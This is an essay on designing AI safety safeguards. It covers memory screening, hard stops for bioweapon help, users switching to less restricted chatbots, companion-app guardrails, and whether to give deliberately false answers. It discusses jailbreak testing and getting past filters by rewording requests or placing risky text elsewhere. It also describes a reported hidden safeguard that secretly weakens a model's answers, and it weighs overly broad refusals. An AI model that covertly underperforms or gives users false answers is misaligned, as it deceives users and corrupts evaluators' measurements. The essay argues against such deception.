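Imported text needs its own check because it can mix facts with instructions. A useful check would keep "allergic to penicillin" but have the user confirm "prefers answers without safety disclaimers", perhaps after showing them a warning they would no longer see. It could also limit that preference to recipes or let it expire after a month. Users should have to confirm only the lines that affect safety, since someone who has to approve 200 imported memories will soon approve them without reading them.

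Claude's classifiers already check memory, files, search results and connected services as well as the latest message, which makes it harder to get past them by moving the risky text elsewhere. But a harmless request can then fail because of something the user didn't type. A user who can't find the cause may delete all saved memory or start again on another service, so the notice about the failed request should identify the source where possible.

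### Where to keep a hard stop

Some answers are too dangerous to give to anyone who might be lying about why they want them. Zhang and colleagues found that people with little biology experience were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology tasks with access to AI models as with only the internet. The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

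The tasks took place on a computer, so they don't show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. But an effective biological weapon could kill so many people that even a small increase in the chance of one matters. This supports always refusing to give the most dangerous details, regardless of persona, memory or stated purpose.

Elsewhere, a company can tolerate some evasion. One reasonable division would be:

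| Request | What one failure could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed help with a biological weapon** | Kill thousands of people | Hard stop |
| **Advanced virology for research** | Help someone prepare serious harm | Refusal, with access for verified researchers |
| **A dangerous dose of a common medicine** | Injure or kill one person | General answer with a warning, and help if there are signs of distress |
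| **A violent scene in a novel** | Upset a reader | Full answer, without real instructions for harm |

The table is based on how bad a failure could be, not on how often people try to get past the safeguard. There is reason to relax a rule if thousands of novelists are rewording requests for a murder scene to get around it, but not if that many people are asking for weapon instructions.

A hard stop also takes a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and in over 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on almost any request). But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A company that tries to defend every rule this thoroughly will spend much of its effort enforcing rules about swearing and fictional violence.

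Broad hard stops also burden honest users. Anthropic initially sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. A company that starts with such a broad restriction should have a plan to narrow it, or scientists will get used to working around it.

### When strict rules send people elsewhere

A safeguard protects only the people who keep using the product. Several of the companion users whom Lee and colleagues interviewed praised Grok for having relatively few guardrails, even though they often disliked its "frat-boy" manner. They were willing to accept a worse companion to get fewer interruptions. Role-players who can't get past Character.AI's filter could also move to a less restricted product, even if it is a worse one.

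Age checks on websites create a similar incentive. After Britain began requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages in July 2025, apps for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose to the top of the country's download charts. A VPN can make a visitor appear to be in another country, where the site may not ask for proof of age. But we can't tell from the downloads how many new users were children and how many were adults who didn't want to hand over identification, or how many children gave up on reaching the sites. The checks could have protected most children even if they drove many adults to VPNs.

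A company can estimate when switching would cancel the benefit of a stricter rule. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 10 of every 10,000 users a year (all these figures are invented). A new rule would reduce this to 6, but some users would move to a less guarded service that harms 30 of every 10,000. If s is the share of users who move, the rule breaks even when

6 × (1 − s) + 30 × s = 10

so s = 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%.

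| Share who move | People harmed per 10,000 original users |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 6 |
| **5%** | 7.2 |
| **17%** | About 10 |
| **25%** | 12 |

The break-even share would be lower if the people who move are especially vulnerable, which is a real possibility with AI companions because the most attached users have the strongest reason to move. If those who move are three times as likely as the average user to come to harm on any service, the break-even share falls to about 5.6%. But if the alternative service harms only 14 of every 10,000 users, half of the original service's users could move before the rule did more harm than good.

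The company's own records would be misleading, because they would show harm among the remaining users falling to 6 per 10,000 or lower even if a quarter of the original users had moved and total harm had risen.

Companies can also use switching as an excuse for weaker safeguards, because any company can argue that its competitors are worse. The argument should count only if there is evidence of how many people switch and what happens to them. It is weakest against a hard stop on weapons, since a company shouldn't provide the instructions just because somebody else might. Rules that cover every major service would reduce switching, although some people could still run a model at home.

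### Protection or interference?

The people who most resent companion guardrails are often those who would lose the most support. Of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed, six described past trauma and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent. About half said the companion met emotional needs that their social circles didn't. One survey respondent said the changes to ChatGPT had taken away their "ability to self-manage". For people like this, a sudden cold reply can feel like losing support just when they asked for it.

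There is also evidence that some people need protection. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. People described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. Shen and colleagues identified three patterns, involving role-play, companionship and an endless search for information. They attribute the appeal partly to a chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want with very little effort.

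Each study's sampling method favours one side. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from active companion communities, while Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "obsession", which found people who already saw their use as a problem. Neither study can show what proportion of companion users benefit or suffer, and the same person could do both.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined a broader collection of 3,383 Reddit posts, written between 2017 and 2025 by people who described romantic relationships with AI. Over time, the discussion moved away from intimacy and towards platform rules, technical problems and consequences in people's lives. The increased talk about rules could mean that the rules became more intrusive, but the increased talk about consequences could mean that the relationships became more harmful, so these posts don't settle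 the question either. The posts end five days after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, so its introduction can explain very little of the shift.

Companies have a stake in this dispute. Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", a message that Shen and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. A company that makes leaving painful while interrupting intimate conversations gives users good reason to doubt its motives.

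The users object more strongly to abrupt changes in a companion's character than to protection itself. A companion could stay recognisable while expressing concern, offering contact details for people who can help and declining to encourage isolation. Users could also set a daily time limit when they are calm and have to wait a day before removing it. With these changes, they would have less need for a persona file to restore the character.

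It is uncertain whether warnings in a trusted companion's voice would make people safer. They may be easier to accept, but their warmth may deepen the dependence they are meant to reduce. A company could compare them with warnings outside that voice in a randomised trial, following users for several months and counting those who leave. Without such evidence, there is a good case for intervening firmly when someone appears to be in danger, but a much weaker one for interrupting every affectionate conversation.

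### Misleading answers

Another proposed safeguard is to give a plausible but wrong answer instead of a refusal. An attacker who is refused knows to reword the request, but one who gets a convincing false answer might stop trying. The false answer could also waste the attacker's time and hide which requests trigger the safeguard.

The closest real example is a hidden safeguard that Anthropic planned at the launch of Fable 5, which would have made the model less effective at some work on building advanced AI. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation, which listed methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal state. Users would have received weaker answers rather than deliberately false ones, but they would have been equally unaware of the change.

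Researchers objected strongly. WinBuzzer (2026) reported concern among researchers that hidden weakening could distort their evaluations of the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologised within days and agreed to tell users when the model refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model. WinBuzzer also reported that the visible version may be easier for attackers to probe and may produce more false alarms while Anthropic improves the classifiers.

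Giving honest users a deliberately wrong answer harms them much more than refusing to answer. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 questions about medicine doses, 990 from honest people and 10 from would-be poisoners. Refusals would inconvenience the 990. If the chatbot gave false doses instead and one in 100 honest people acted on theirs without checking, about 10 people would take or give the wrong amount. Once the practice became known, the poisoners would have good reason to distrust the answer and might check it elsewhere.

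A false answer also removes the honest user's chance to correct the mistake. A nurse who gets a refusal can explain the situation, apply for verified access or consult a colleague, but won't know to do any of this after getting a wrong dose. Once nurses learned that the chatbot sometimes gave deliberately false answers, they would have to doubt its correct ones too, and many would sensibly move to another service.

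Deliberately giving false answers is easiest to justify for weapon instructions, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for them. But a false chemical procedure could still cause an explosion or release a poisonous gas, and the classifier might have flagged a student by mistake. A company that wants to hide its exact boundary can refuse without revealing which detail triggered the refusal. Honest users then get less help correcting a mistaken refusal, but they aren't given false instructions.
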